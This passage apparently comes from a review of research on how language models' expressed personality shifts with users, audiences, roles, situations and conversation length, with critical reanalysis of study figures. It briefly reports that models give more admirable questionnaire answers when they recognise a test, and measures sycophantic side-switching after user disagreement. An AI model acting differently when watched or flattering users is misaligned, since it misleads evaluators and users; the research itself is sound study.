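Because the usual rate is subtracted, rarely using a word does not raise a speaker's score. A score of 0.44 for the noun "bread" would mean that ChatGPT is 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it when the user has just used it. Blevins averaged the scores over nine types of function word and 100 frequent nouns, with up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. The table gives the English results.

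| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People to people, everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People to people, technical support | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

ChatGPT adapted its use of function words to its users about twice as much as they adapted theirs to it, and its use of nouns three times as much. It adapted more than they did in all eight languages. Users adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

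The gap for nouns probably overstates how much ChatGPT copies style, since a useful answer to a question about bread has to mention bread. ChatGPT exchanges were also about 15 times as long as the everyday dialogues, which gave more opportunities to repeat nouns. The gap for function words is harder to explain by subject matter, but it is only about 3 percentage points. The ChatGPT conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently.

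### Copying words without copying a personality

A model can copy a user's vocabulary without changing its apparent personality. Suppose a user writes, "My sourdough isn't rising and I don't know why." Here are two invented replies:

> Don't worry, sourdough often doesn't rise the first time. Let's work out why.

> Your sourdough isn't rising because you didn't read the recipe.

Both replies repeat "sourdough", mention rising and contain negations, so they would get similar convergence scores. Readers would rate the first as much more agreeable. High convergence therefore doesn't show that a model's traits have moved towards the user's.

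Matching users' pronouns and negations can change a model's trait scores, because formulas based on LIWC, a word-counting program, often include those words. If a model's LIWC-based neuroticism score rises when users write "I" and "not" more often, a tester should check whether human readers also find the replies more anxious.

Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025), in *Chameleon LLMs*, came closer to testing all five traits. They had GPT-4o mini play users with exaggerated personalities, such as "chronically cynical", and talk to seven chatbots that had a helper's role but no assigned personality. Each chatbot answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire before the conversation and again afterwards, with the whole conversation in its prompt. They ran 1,000 conversations per chatbot.

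The chatbots' scores tended to move towards the users'. The correlation between a user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score averaged 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, 0.31 for extraversion and 0.27 for openness. It was weakest for emotional stability. Telling GPT-4o mini not to imitate the user didn't significantly reduce the effect.

Chatbots became more agreeable when the user was less emotionally stable (*r* = −0.30), as a person might with someone who is upset, so not all of the changes were imitation.

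These are self-reports, though, and the conversation may have influenced the questionnaire answers without influencing the chatbot's replies. The study's check with real conversations makes this more plausible. Xing and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 600 conversations between people and earlier ChatGPT models, as if it had taken part in them. Its scores shifted in line with the users' apparent traits, although it had written none of the replies. GPT-4o mini had also estimated those users' traits from the same transcripts, which could make the two sets of scores agree. In the main experiment, the situation and the speakers' roles varied along with the user's personality, so they may have contributed to the shift.

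*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* reports mirroring in Gemma 2 27B's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The effects were very large, with *d* from 3.4 to 6.4 over 2,940 simulated conversations. But activations can differ clearly between two users without readers noticing a difference in the text.

### Recognising a child's voice

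A model that can recognise its audience may still not adapt to it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun et al., 2026) tested eight models that accept speech, using 521 questions read by synthetic child and adult voices. The prompt described how children and adults like their answers and told the model to match the speaker. An LLM judge decided which group each answer suited. In a sample answer for children, the body repairs muscles "like a tiny construction crew with protein bricks", while the adult version discusses protein synthesis.

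| What the model received | Child-style answers to children | Child-style answers to adults |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 70% | 63% |
| Voice and stated age | 95% | 38% |
| Transcript and stated age | 94% | 39% |

(Averages over the eight models.)

The speaker's voice changed the share of child-style answers by only 7 percentage points, compared with 57 when the prompt also stated the speaker's age. With a transcript and no stated age, about 40 per cent of answers were in the child style, and using audio of any voice raised that share. Ambilduke and colleagues suggest that speech training favours a conversational manner.

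Failure to recognise the speaker's age doesn't fully explain this. One of the models, Qwen3-Omni, identified 99 per cent of the child voices and 75 per cent of the adult ones when asked, but it still gave 74 per cent of adults a child-style answer. Testers should therefore state the child's age when testing whether a model can write for a child, and use voice or spelling alone only to test whether the model picks up the cue.

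The study didn't score personality. The child style was friendlier and more playful, so readers might well rate it as more agreeable and extraverted, but people also become more playful when they explain things to children.

### Observers

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo tested whether an observer affects a model's style. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI has consciousness, in 100 debates of ten rounds each. The only planned difference was a notice in the prompt, which had five versions, each used in 20 debates. Three versions said that someone was monitoring and evaluating the debate: university researchers, an unnamed observer or an automated AI system. One said that nobody was watching. The last said that researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring it.

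Messages averaged 1,239 characters with the researchers as an audience and 1,198 with nobody watching. The difference is only about seven words, but the effect size (*d*) is about 2.4 because length hardly varied from one debate to the next. Vocabulary became more varied during the debates under every notice. The increase differed significantly between only two notices: it was 25 per cent when university researchers were monitoring and 18 per cent when they were only an audience.

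Sentiment did not differ significantly between the notices. This is consistent with the idea that style can change while emotional tone stays the same, but a philosophical debate gives little reason to express emotion. The monitoring notices may also have suggested to the models that they were being tested, and models give more admirable questionnaire answers when they recognise a test.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report a second run with nearly identical vocabulary results. For three of the four notices they repeated, the averages matched to within 0.1 percentage points. Two independent sets of 20 debates should usually differ by a point or two, so such a close match makes the replication hard to interpret.

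### A test with three readers

No published study appears to have scored all five traits in a model's writing while changing only the audience. Islam scored emotional tone but had no human texts for comparison, and Xing and colleagues scored self-reports. The evidence is therefore indirect, but a fairly small experiment could test the question directly.

A model would write letters about Mr Harris to a seven-year-old who bought buns from him, to a professional baker who never met him, and to his widow. Every letter would be about 150 words long and mention the same four facts: he died last week, he used the same sourdough starter for thirty years, his apprentice has kept it alive, and the shop will reopen in a month. The prompt would identify the reader but not specify a personality.

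Sixty people would each write all three letters from the same instructions, and the model would write sixty letters to each reader. Raters who don't know which letters came from the model would score each letter for the five traits, valence and arousal. Existing data can't easily replace the human letters. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* introduces 5,001 psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in different contexts, but people on Reddit usually change subject as well as audience when they move between communities.

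The table gives invented results for people and for three ways the model might behave.

| | Agreeableness: child, baker, widow | Valence: child, baker, widow |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0, 3.4, 4.2 | 3.8, 3.2, 2.4 |
| Model with fixed character and fixed tone | 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 |
| Model with fixed character and adapted tone | 4.3, 3.7, 4.5 | 3.9, 3.3, 2.5 |
| Model with changed character | 4.3, 2.8, 4.5 | 3.9, 3.3, 2.5 |

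The model with a fixed tone writes to everyone in the same way, and would probably sound too cheerful to the widow. The model with an adapted tone changes with its audience as people do, but is always 0.3 points more agreeable than they are. This pattern is close to what Anthropic says it wants from Claude. The model with a changed character is kinder than people are to the child and the widow, but ruder than they are to the baker. Its valence scores are the same as those of the model with an adapted tone, so measuring tone alone would not reveal the change in character.

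The tester can tell the three models apart by calculating the extra shift, as with writing formats. This is the model's change between two readers minus people's change. People's letters are 0.6 points more agreeable to the child than to the baker. The extra shift is −0.6 for the model that keeps a fixed tone, 0 for the model that adapts its tone and 0.9 for the model whose character changes. The tester would repeat the calculation for the other traits and pairs of readers, because a model could stay equally agreeable but become much more anxious when writing to the widow.

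The comparison is more precise if each person writes all three letters. If the standard deviations are the same as in the formats example (0.6 for people and 0.25 for the model) and two letters by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the extra shift is about ±0.18 points. If different people wrote to each reader, it would be about ±0.23. Both intervals are narrow enough to distinguish the three patterns in the table, at least for letters about Mr Harris.

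The same letters can test the other kinds of audience. To include an observer, the prompt could ask for the letter to the baker but add that the widow will read it too. Bell's theory predicts that the letter will shift towards the one written to her, but less than if she were the addressee.

To test an inferred audience, the tester would replace the prompt's description of the reader with a message from that person for the model to answer. The child's message might be short and misspelt, and the baker's full of technical terms. To distinguish adapting to the reader from copying the message's style, the tester could add a message whose writer claims to be a baker but uses a child's spelling and vocabulary. If the reply becomes simpler and more playful, the model is responding to the style of the message despite the stated profession.

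## Testing the same personality prompt in different roles and situations

A role changes a model's goal as well as its audience. A salesperson's goal is to sell a microwave oven and a customer's is to buy one that works, so a model told to be imaginative may have many chances to do so in small talk but few in a shop. Testers can measure how much this matters by keeping the trait prompt the same, changing the role or situation, and scoring the results.

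### Selling a microwave oven

The most comprehensive experiment of this kind is in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, by Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026). GPT-5.2 played one of three roles: a chat partner called Alice, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there. It also played the other speaker, who had a role but no assigned personality.

The character's prompt either specified no trait or described a high level of one Big Five trait. For extraversion, the description was "active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative". Some prompts also asked the character to be as emotional, or as rational, as possible. Six personality conditions, three roles and three expressive styles (emotional, rational or no instruction) make 54 combinations. Each combination had 20 ten-turn dialogues per language, for a total of 1,080 in English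 and 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the character on each trait from 1 to 5.

For each trait, Nagao and colleagues compared dialogues prompted for that trait with dialogues that had no trait prompt. The table gives omega squared, the share of the variation in the English scores that each factor explains.

| Trait scored | Trait prompt | Role | Expressive style | Interactions | Unexplained |
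|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

(The last two columns come from adding up the published shares.)

A prompt for neuroticism largely determined how neurotic the character seemed, but a prompt for conscientiousness explained only about a sixth as much of how conscientious it seemed as the style instruction did. Roles also produced traits without any trait prompt, much as assigned occupations do. Salespeople and customers seemed more conscientious and less open than chat partners.

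With no style instruction, the extraversion prompt had much the same effect in all three roles, and the estimated interaction between prompt and role was zero. The effect of an "imaginative" prompt on openness, however, depended heavily on the role. Salespeople had similar profiles whichever trait their prompt described, unless it was neuroticism. An emotional style made a conscientious character seem less conscientious in chat, but not in the shop.

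### Why the shares depend on the design

The prompt accounts for a large share of the variation in neuroticism partly because scores reached the top of the scale. In the chat role, every character with the neuroticism prompt scored the maximum of 5 in all three styles. The prompt described the character as "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying", so an emotional style could add little. Scores fixed at 5 also don't vary between runs, which raises the prompt's share. With a milder prompt, such as "a bit anxious", the role might explain more of the variation.

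The small share for agreeableness may have the opposite cause. All the trait prompts asked for high levels, and models tend to be agreeable by default. When half the dialogues have a prompt and half don't, the variance due to the prompt is a quarter of the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. For example, the variance would be 0.01 if a prompt for kindness raised the score from 4.4 to 4.6, but 2.25 if a prompt for rudeness lowered it to 1.4. Prompts moved GPT-4o almost to the bottom of the agreeableness scale on a questionnaire, so a low-agreeableness prompt might well have accounted for more of the variance here than role and style.

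The share of variation that a personality prompt explains also depends on what else varies. The openness prompt explained 73% of the variation in chat when only the style changed along with the prompt, but 25% when only the role did.

The large effects of style need the most caution, because the judge's instructions overlapped with the style instructions. The judge's instructions defined neuroticism partly as "negative emotional expression", which is close to the emotional style, and conscientiousness partly as "structured responses", which is close to the rational style. The style also affected the topic. In the sample dialogues with no trait prompt, the emotional Alice tells her friend Mary that she feels lonely and overwhelmed, and Mary comforts her, while the rational Alice plans Monday's work with Mary's help. If Alice had been just as emotional about a wonderful holiday, she would probably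 have seemed less neurotic. Fixing the topic in advance would show how much of the effect comes from style alone.

Roles have a similar problem, as Nagao and colleagues acknowledge, since moving from chat to the shop changes the subject and the goal too.

A second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rescored the English dialogues. Its ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, perhaps because agreeableness scores varied less. The two judges' average scores for the same condition typically differed by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the trait. No people rated the dialogues, so the results show how personality prompts affect language models' ratings, and possibly people's.

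English and Japanese averages typically differed by 0.3 to 0.5 points. For every trait except neuroticism, changing the language therefore affected scores no more than changing the judge did. Emotional chat with no trait prompt seemed more neurotic in English than in Japanese, and a neurotic salesperson with a rational style also seemed calmer in Japanese. The judge's instructions were in English for both languages, which may have contributed to these differences.

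### Small talk, a refund, a fire and a failed exam

Han, Kwon and Gratch compared situations that differ more in mood. They gave an agent a high or low level of one trait and had it talk to a partner with no assigned personality. There were four tasks:

- Ice-breaking: the agent answered three casual questions, such as what it liked to do in its free time.
- Negotiation: the agent was a buyer who wanted a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed.
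- Group decision: the two agents had to agree on an order for rescuing five artworks from a museum fire, starting from opposite rankings.
- Empathetic dialogue: the agent responded to someone in distress, for example after failing a certification exam again.

An LLM judge rated traits and emotional tone, a trained classifier also scored traits, and LIWC counted words.

| | Ice-breaking | Negotiation | Group decision | Empathetic dialogue |
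|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive | Negative | Moderate | Positive |
| Arousal | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Gap between high and low prompts, LLM judge | Clear | Weaker | Clear | Weaker |
| Positive-emotion words, agreeable agents | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Positive-emotion words, disagreeable agents | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The agent's judged tone changed sensibly with the task. It sounded lively in small talk and tense in the dispute. With the person who had failed the exam, it sounded positive and calm rather than gloomy, as someone offering comfort might.

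How much the situation weakened a trait prompt depended on the scorer. In ice-breaking, both the judge's and the classifier's scores differed clearly between high and low prompts. In the group decision, the difference remained clear in the judge's scores but was reduced in the classifier's. Only the judge had information about the task, so it could score the same sentence as pushy in one setting and helpful in another.

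The word counts barely changed between tasks, which looks more like a problem with the data than evidence of a stable personality. Agreeable buyers in an angry dispute used the same share of positive words as agreeable agents chatting about their free time. Swear words made up 1.0 per cent of disagreeable agents' words in all four tasks, including when they were comforting someone. Han, Kwon and Gratch attribute the limited variation to LIWC using different word categories for different traits, but that wouldn't explain why a single category stayed constant across tasks.

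The neuroticism results also seem to have their labels reversed. The prompt for high neuroticism described someone "anxious, moody, insecure", but in ice-breaking, agents listed as high in neuroticism used fewer negative-emotion words than those listed as low (2.5 against 4.3 per cent) and used "I" less often (5.2 against 9.2 per cent). Han, Kwon and Gratch say the direction matches earlier research, citing *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*. However, that meta-analysis scores emotional stability, and in it more stable people use slightly fewer negative words (*r* = −0.11) and "I" slightly less often (−0.09). "High" in these rows therefore probably means high emotional stability. Without the dialogues to confirm this, it is safer not to use the rows.

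The situation affected the outcomes far more than any trait did. Averaged over the ten personality conditions, agents reached agreement in 7 per cent of negotiations and 65 per cent of group decisions. Agreeable agents reached agreement more often than disagreeable ones in both negotiations (20 per cent against 0 per cent) and group decisions (90 per cent against 70 per cent). But every condition's rate is a multiple of 10 per cent, which suggests ten dialogues per condition. If so, agreeable agents reached only two agreements in negotiation and disagreeable agents none. Even if personality had no effect, two agreements would both fall in the same group 47 per cent of the time.

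Concessions are a more detailed measure than a yes-or-no outcome. Agreeable buyers eventually gave up more than 40 per cent of the refund, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10 per cent for most of the dialogue. In the group decision, Han, Kwon and Gratch added up how many places each artwork had moved from the agent's original ranking. A total of 12 would mean the agent had fully adopted its partner's original ranking. Agreeable and open agents reached about 6 or 7, while agents low in those traits stayed below 3. Agreeableness therefore seems to have had a similar effect on concessions in both tasks, even though the tone was very different.

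### Imagining a divorce

A tester can also keep the task the same and tell the model that something has happened to it. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four models and two agent systems the NEO-FFI, a 60-item self-report questionnaire that scores each Big Five trait from 12 to 60. They then described a setting, such as a bar or a workplace, and a life event, such as a marriage or a job loss, and gave the questionnaire again.

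Under neutral conditions, the scores were fairly stable. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o mini to 0.96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the reliability of scores averaged over repeated runs was at least 0.91. The averaged figures are high partly because the researchers repeated any set of runs whose averaged reliability was 0.8 or lower. Describing a situation lowered single-run reliability in all five systems for which they report it, with the largest drops, 0.10 each, in Gemini and CAMEL.

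The average scores moved more. The table gives the main changes that Yu and colleagues describe, in points on the 12-to-60 scale.

| System | Described places | Described life events |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up by as much as 10 | Extraversion up by as much as 9 after a new relationship or marriage |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Increases of more than 7 in a bar | Neuroticism up by more than 14 after divorce |
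| GPT-4o mini | Conscientiousness down by about 2 | Neuroticism up by 12 and extraversion down by 10 after divorce |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Conscientiousness down by about 2 | Neuroticism up by as much as 18 after negative events |
| CAMEL | Conscientiousness and extraversion down by 4 to 6 | Similar falls, with neuroticism up |
| AutoGen | Conscientiousness down by nearly 20 | Conscientiousness down by 16 to 18 after job loss or graduation |

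CAMEL and AutoGen are software frameworks for running models as agents, and both used GPT-4o mini in this test. Describing a place to the model lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points when it was used directly, but by nearly 20 inside AutoGen. Testers should therefore evaluate the whole product, including its surrounding software and instructions, not just the model.

These shifts are weak evidence of instability because the prompt encouraged them. It included the instruction to "immerse yourself fully in this situation" and a note that the place and event might influence the model's reactions. A model that reports feeling anxious after a divorce is therefore following its instructions. The prompt also included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which the neutral prompt left out. A fairer control would use the same wording, scores and answers but describe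 an uneventful day.

Yu and colleagues' effect sizes also don't support their conclusion that life events change models far more than people, often ten times as much. Each effect size is a change divided by a standard deviation, which reflects differences between individuals for people but differences between runs for a model. A 6-point fall in extraversion would be an effect of 0.75 if people's scores had a standard deviation of 8, but 12 if a model's runs had a standard deviation of 0.5. This probably explains why Gemini's extraversion has a published effect of −18.5 after divorce. The human studies also measured people before and after real events, whereas the models were only asked to imagine them.

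The results for two of the models have a more serious problem. Each of Claude Sonnet 4's 30 published effects of life events equals, to within rounding, the human effect multiplied by 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, or 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-OSS has the same pattern with different multipliers. Independent measurements would not produce this pattern. The published effects also contradict the description of the results. In the description, Claude's neuroticism rises by 14 points after divorce, but in the published effects it falls slightly. The changes in the table above come from that description, so they need replication before anyone relies on them to compare models.

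Specifying a model's traits in its prompt may make it less responsive to a situation. A description of a divorce raised GPT-4o mini's neuroticism by about 12 points when it had no assigned personality, but by only 3.6 when its prompt set neuroticism to a medium level. The limits of the scale matter more when the assigned level is extreme. Characters set to low neuroticism started at about 14, close to the minimum, and rose by 6.2 points. Those set to high started at 55 and fell by 2.7, perhaps because they had so little room to rise.

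### Playing a patient

Unlike these experiments, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how people behave in the same situations as the models. It uses 21 conversations between clinicians and actors playing patients with respiratory complaints. Ten models played the same patients and answered the same 1,095 clinician turns. Each model received a profile of symptoms and history, the ten most recent messages, and a running summary of the patient's state. A classifier then labelled the emotion in each reply.

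| Emotion | Human actors | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Models playing patients expressed fear more than three times as often as the actors did, even though models' ordinary writing tends to be more cheerful and less anxious than people's. Correcting a model's patients for the excess cheerfulness found in its reviews or emails would make the patients even less realistic.

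The gap was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed the actors' share of neutral replies by 11 to 12 percentage points, and Mixtral 8x7B missed it by 28. Mixtral also averaged 90 words a turn, compared with the actors' 13, and a longer reply has more room for emotion. But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o averaged only 12 words a turn and still missed the neutral share by 22 points.

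The classifier's scores may also reflect the subject matter. One patient's main complaint was a cough that brings up "gunk", which the classifier could easily label as disgust. The models also stuck more closely to the clinician's questions than the actors did, and used fewer interjections such as "um" and "yeah". More talk about symptoms and fewer casual replies could make a transcript seem more emotional even if the patient was no more upset.

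Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues didn't test the same models in another role, so the patient role may not be why they expressed so much emotion. The running summary also tracked the patient's emotional state, which may have encouraged the models to express it. The actors were only a stand-in for real patients, who may be more frightened. Still, the models' patients were too emotional for a training tool meant to replace the actors.

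### Inconsistency or adaptation

Han, Kwon and Gratch interpret the changes in their agents as adaptation. Under Whole Trait Theory, an extraverted agent may be livelier in small talk than in a dispute without losing its personality. Yu and colleagues also see some value in such changes, but they worry that large ones could undermine users' trust, and they want developers to limit them.

A different criticism is that models adapt too little. Harry and Feng found that simulated people with fixed written personas behaved almost the same in every situation, varying much less than real people do. They also report that *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* attributed 72 to 74 per cent of the variation in Reddit users' expressed traits to changes within each person, although that figure includes measurement noise. Models given personas did not follow those changes, which is why the paper's title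 describes them as "state-blind".

Models can respond too much to a situation and too little to the character they are playing. In Nagao and colleagues' shop setting, most characters took on a similar salesperson's profile. Human salespeople also follow conventions, but one may become bolder at work while another becomes stiff. Psychologists call a person's regular responses to particular situations if–then patterns. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, who explained these patterns by how a person's goals and expectations interact with the situation. Someone who is reliably bold with customers and shy with colleagues has a consistent personality, even though a single extraversion score would not show this.

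Harry and Feng argue that fixed personas, however detailed, can't reproduce these individual patterns, and prove it under two assumptions. In their example, a resident might ignore a flood warning texted by the city but leave when a neighbour knocks, whereas a persona described only as "distrusts authorities" would lead us to predict that no warning works. The persona's writer could add "ignores officials but listens to neighbours", but this fix should work only for patterns the writer already knows about.

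Their alternative has the situation select an identity, such as parent or employee, before the model responds. This came closer than fixed personas to real people's variation on all five traits. But it didn't reproduce the main result of a real survey about clinical trial recruitment, in which the most effective advertisement depended on how much a person trusted the healthcare system. The individual part of the response was close to zero in every system they tested, so their experiment can't yet show which design captures it better.

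To tell inconsistency from adaptation, a tester needs at least two characters and two sets of situations. Suppose a talkative character and a quiet one each act as a chat partner and as a salesperson. The tester then repeats the experiment with new small talk and a new product. The table shows hypothetical changes in extraversion from the chat role to the sales role.

| | First set: talkative, quiet | Second set: talkative, quiet |
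|---|---|---|
| Shared response to the role | +0.5, +0.5 | +0.4, +0.5 |
| Characteristic responses | −0.2, +0.8 | −0.1, +0.8 |
| Inconsistency | −0.2, +0.8 | +0.7, −0.3 |

With only the first set, the characteristic and inconsistent responses would look identical. Repeating the same prompt wouldn't distinguish them either, because both could be reliable for that one product. For the same reason, Nagao and colleagues' 20 dialogues per condition show that the interactions are unlikely to be chance differences between runs, but not that the same interactions would appear in a car showroom.

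A tester can also check whether the change has a sensible cause and ends when that cause does. A model playing a salesperson may reasonably become firmer when a customer gets angry, but it should soften again after the customer calms down. Its manner should not change because the customer is named Anna instead of Mary.

Examining the model's internal features could also help. *From Representations to Behaviors* identifies features linked to each Big Five trait and reports that adjusting them moved the trait up or down across varied situations. If a trait prompt activates the same features in chat and in the shop, even when the character sounds different, that would suggest the model is adapting the trait to the role. If the prompt activates them only in chat, the role has probably displaced it.

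None of these checks shows whether a model adapts by the right amount. That requires a comparison with people. The patient study suggests that a model can adapt in an understandable direction but too strongly. Han, Kwon and Gratch based their refund dispute and empathetic dialogue on published datasets of conversations between people, so a tester could score those conversations with the same judge and see whether people's tone changes as much as the agents' does. Testing individual if–then patterns would require new data from the same people in both situations, with a personality score for each person.

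## Checking whether a prompted personality lasts and changes behaviour

A trait prompt that shifts scores in letters and reviews may still be of little practical use. A bakery that wants a brusque, funny chatbot needs it to still be both in its twentieth reply. A researcher simulating stubborn negotiators needs them to refuse bad offers, not just call themselves stubborn.

### Eighteen turns of conversation

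In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured how long personas last in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The personas were adults with strong, moderate or few symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which involves inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness.

The first experiment used separate conversations. In character, the model described a typical workday and answered a 12-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 36. Three LLM judges, who did not see the persona prompt, then used the description to fill in the observer's version of the questionnaire. The researchers wrote each persona in three wordings and ran each combination of model, persona and wording 50 times.

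| Persona | Self-report score (SD) | Judges' score (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 (4.5) | 2.2 (1.8) |
| Few symptoms | 1.2 (1.5) | 0.4 (1.9) |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 (4.0) | 15.6 (3.8) |
| Strong symptoms | 29.0 (2.6) | 20.0 (2.7) |

The persona accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in both kinds of score. The persona, model and wording together left about 7 per cent unexplained, which Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues interpret as strong stability.

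Like a reliability figure, that percentage depends on how different the personas are. If they had been half as far apart and nothing else had changed, the unexplained share of the self-report scores would have been about 22 per cent. The 7 per cent also includes some differences caused by wording, because the statistical model wrongly assumes that a change of wording affects every persona equally. One wording of the moderate persona set each symptom at "3 out of 7" and led to an average self-report of 15.1, while another used words like "sometimes" and led to 21.1. The 7 per cent therefore overstates how much runs with a single fixed prompt differed.

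A baseline without a persona needs more than one measure. The moderate prompt raised self-reported scores only 3.8 points above the default, but it raised the judges' ratings by more than 13 points, because the workday descriptions the models wrote without a persona contained almost no symptoms.

In the second experiment, each character talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions and gave no opinions. The model answered the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18, and the judges rated everything the character had written up to that point.

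| | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms, self-report | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong symptoms, judges | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms, self-report | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms, judges | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| No persona, judges | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The self-reports stayed about the same, but the expressed symptoms weakened. In the judges' scores, the gap between the strong persona and no persona shrank by about a quarter, from 16.1 points to 12.2.

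The persona may have been weaker in the later turns than these figures suggest, because the judges also reread the early turns. If a judge's score is roughly an average over the turns, the strong persona scored 17.5 in turns 1 to 6, 13.1 in turns 7 to 12 (2 × 15.3 − 17.5) and 11.4 in turns 13 to 18 (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3), a drop of about a third overall.

The decline has other possible explanations. The conversation may have drifted to subjects that gave the character fewer chances to mention lost keys and missed deadlines, and a partner with no opinions may have given it little to react to. The judges may also score long texts differently from short ones. Five psychologists checked the judges' ratings and agreed with them closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.95), but they read only 20 workday descriptions and none of the long conversations. Giving the judges only the last six turns would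 show whether length was the problem.

The strong persona faded more in some models than in others, so a tester can't assume that a persona that lasts in one model will last in another. GPT-5.1 lost 5.5 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 4.8, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 1.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.3.

The stable self-reports are weak evidence that a character lasts. The persona description stays in the prompt and mentions much the same symptoms as the questionnaire, so the model can answer correctly at turn 18 from the description alone, even if its recent replies were out of character. If earlier questionnaires remain in the conversation, the model can also copy its previous answers, as models do with ordinary personality tests.

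### From ADHD to the Big Five

The ADHD personas' unfinished projects, careless mistakes and missed appointments would all count towards low scores on conscientiousness, a Big Five trait, so it is reasonable to expect a prompt for a disorganised character to fade similarly. The personas have little to do with openness or agreeableness, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues say their results may not extend to other characteristics.

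ADHD and Big Five personas also differ in how they show up in text. ADHD symptoms are mostly things that happen to a person during the day, so a character can run out of them or change the subject. Rudeness can appear in any reply, which may make a disagreeable character easier to sustain. Because the ADHD scale runs from no symptoms to many, while a Big Five trait has two opposite ends, the study can't show whether an "extremely silent" character gradually becomes chatty.

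If prompted personalities drift back towards a model's default, the change should be easiest to see in those least like the default. Most models are already agreeable, so a rude character would become kinder, but an agreeable one could drift all the way back without anyone noticing. A long conversation with a friendly chatbot is therefore little evidence that a brusque one would stay brusque.

Other instructions can fade too. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models followed an instruction less closely as a dialogue went on, and simple safeguards halved the drift. Repeating the trait prompt every few turns is an obvious thing to try when a character fades, but *Stable Personas* recommends reinforcement without testing it.

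### What self-reports say about choices

Even a prompted personality that lasts may change only how the model talks. Han and colleagues looked for a link between self-reports and behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models answered the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control in pursuit of goals. They also did four tasks, which produced five behaviour scores. Han and colleagues used research on people to predict which traits should go with more or less of each behaviour.

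| Behaviour | How the task measures it | Traits expected to raise it | Traits expected to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Number of 32 face-down cards the model chooses to turn over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Stereotyping | How far it pairs one social group's names with good words and another's with bad | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
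| Overconfidence | Confidence in factual answers compared with their accuracy | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Inconsistency | Change in confidence when the model sees its own answer again | Neuroticism | The other four traits |
| Sycophancy | Switching sides on a moral dilemma after a user disagrees | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | Openness |

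About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across all the models, for example, higher self-reported neuroticism went with less sycophancy and higher conscientiousness with more overconfidence, both the opposite of the pattern in people. Agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models, as expected, but with less in the small ones.

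When all links are counted, whether significant or not, the larger models matched the direction seen in humans more often. GPT-4o matched it for 68 per cent of links and Qwen3 235B for 82 per cent, but only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

This test made a link between self-reports and behaviour hard to detect. The questionnaires and tasks ran in separate conversations that shared only settings such as the temperature and a short system prompt, for example "You are a helpful assistant". The analysis therefore tested whether the settings that made a model call itself slightly more agreeable also made it switch sides slightly more often. Tuned models' self-reports vary little between such settings, so there was little variation to compare with behaviour. A null result here doesn't rule out a link when a prompt changes the trait a lot.

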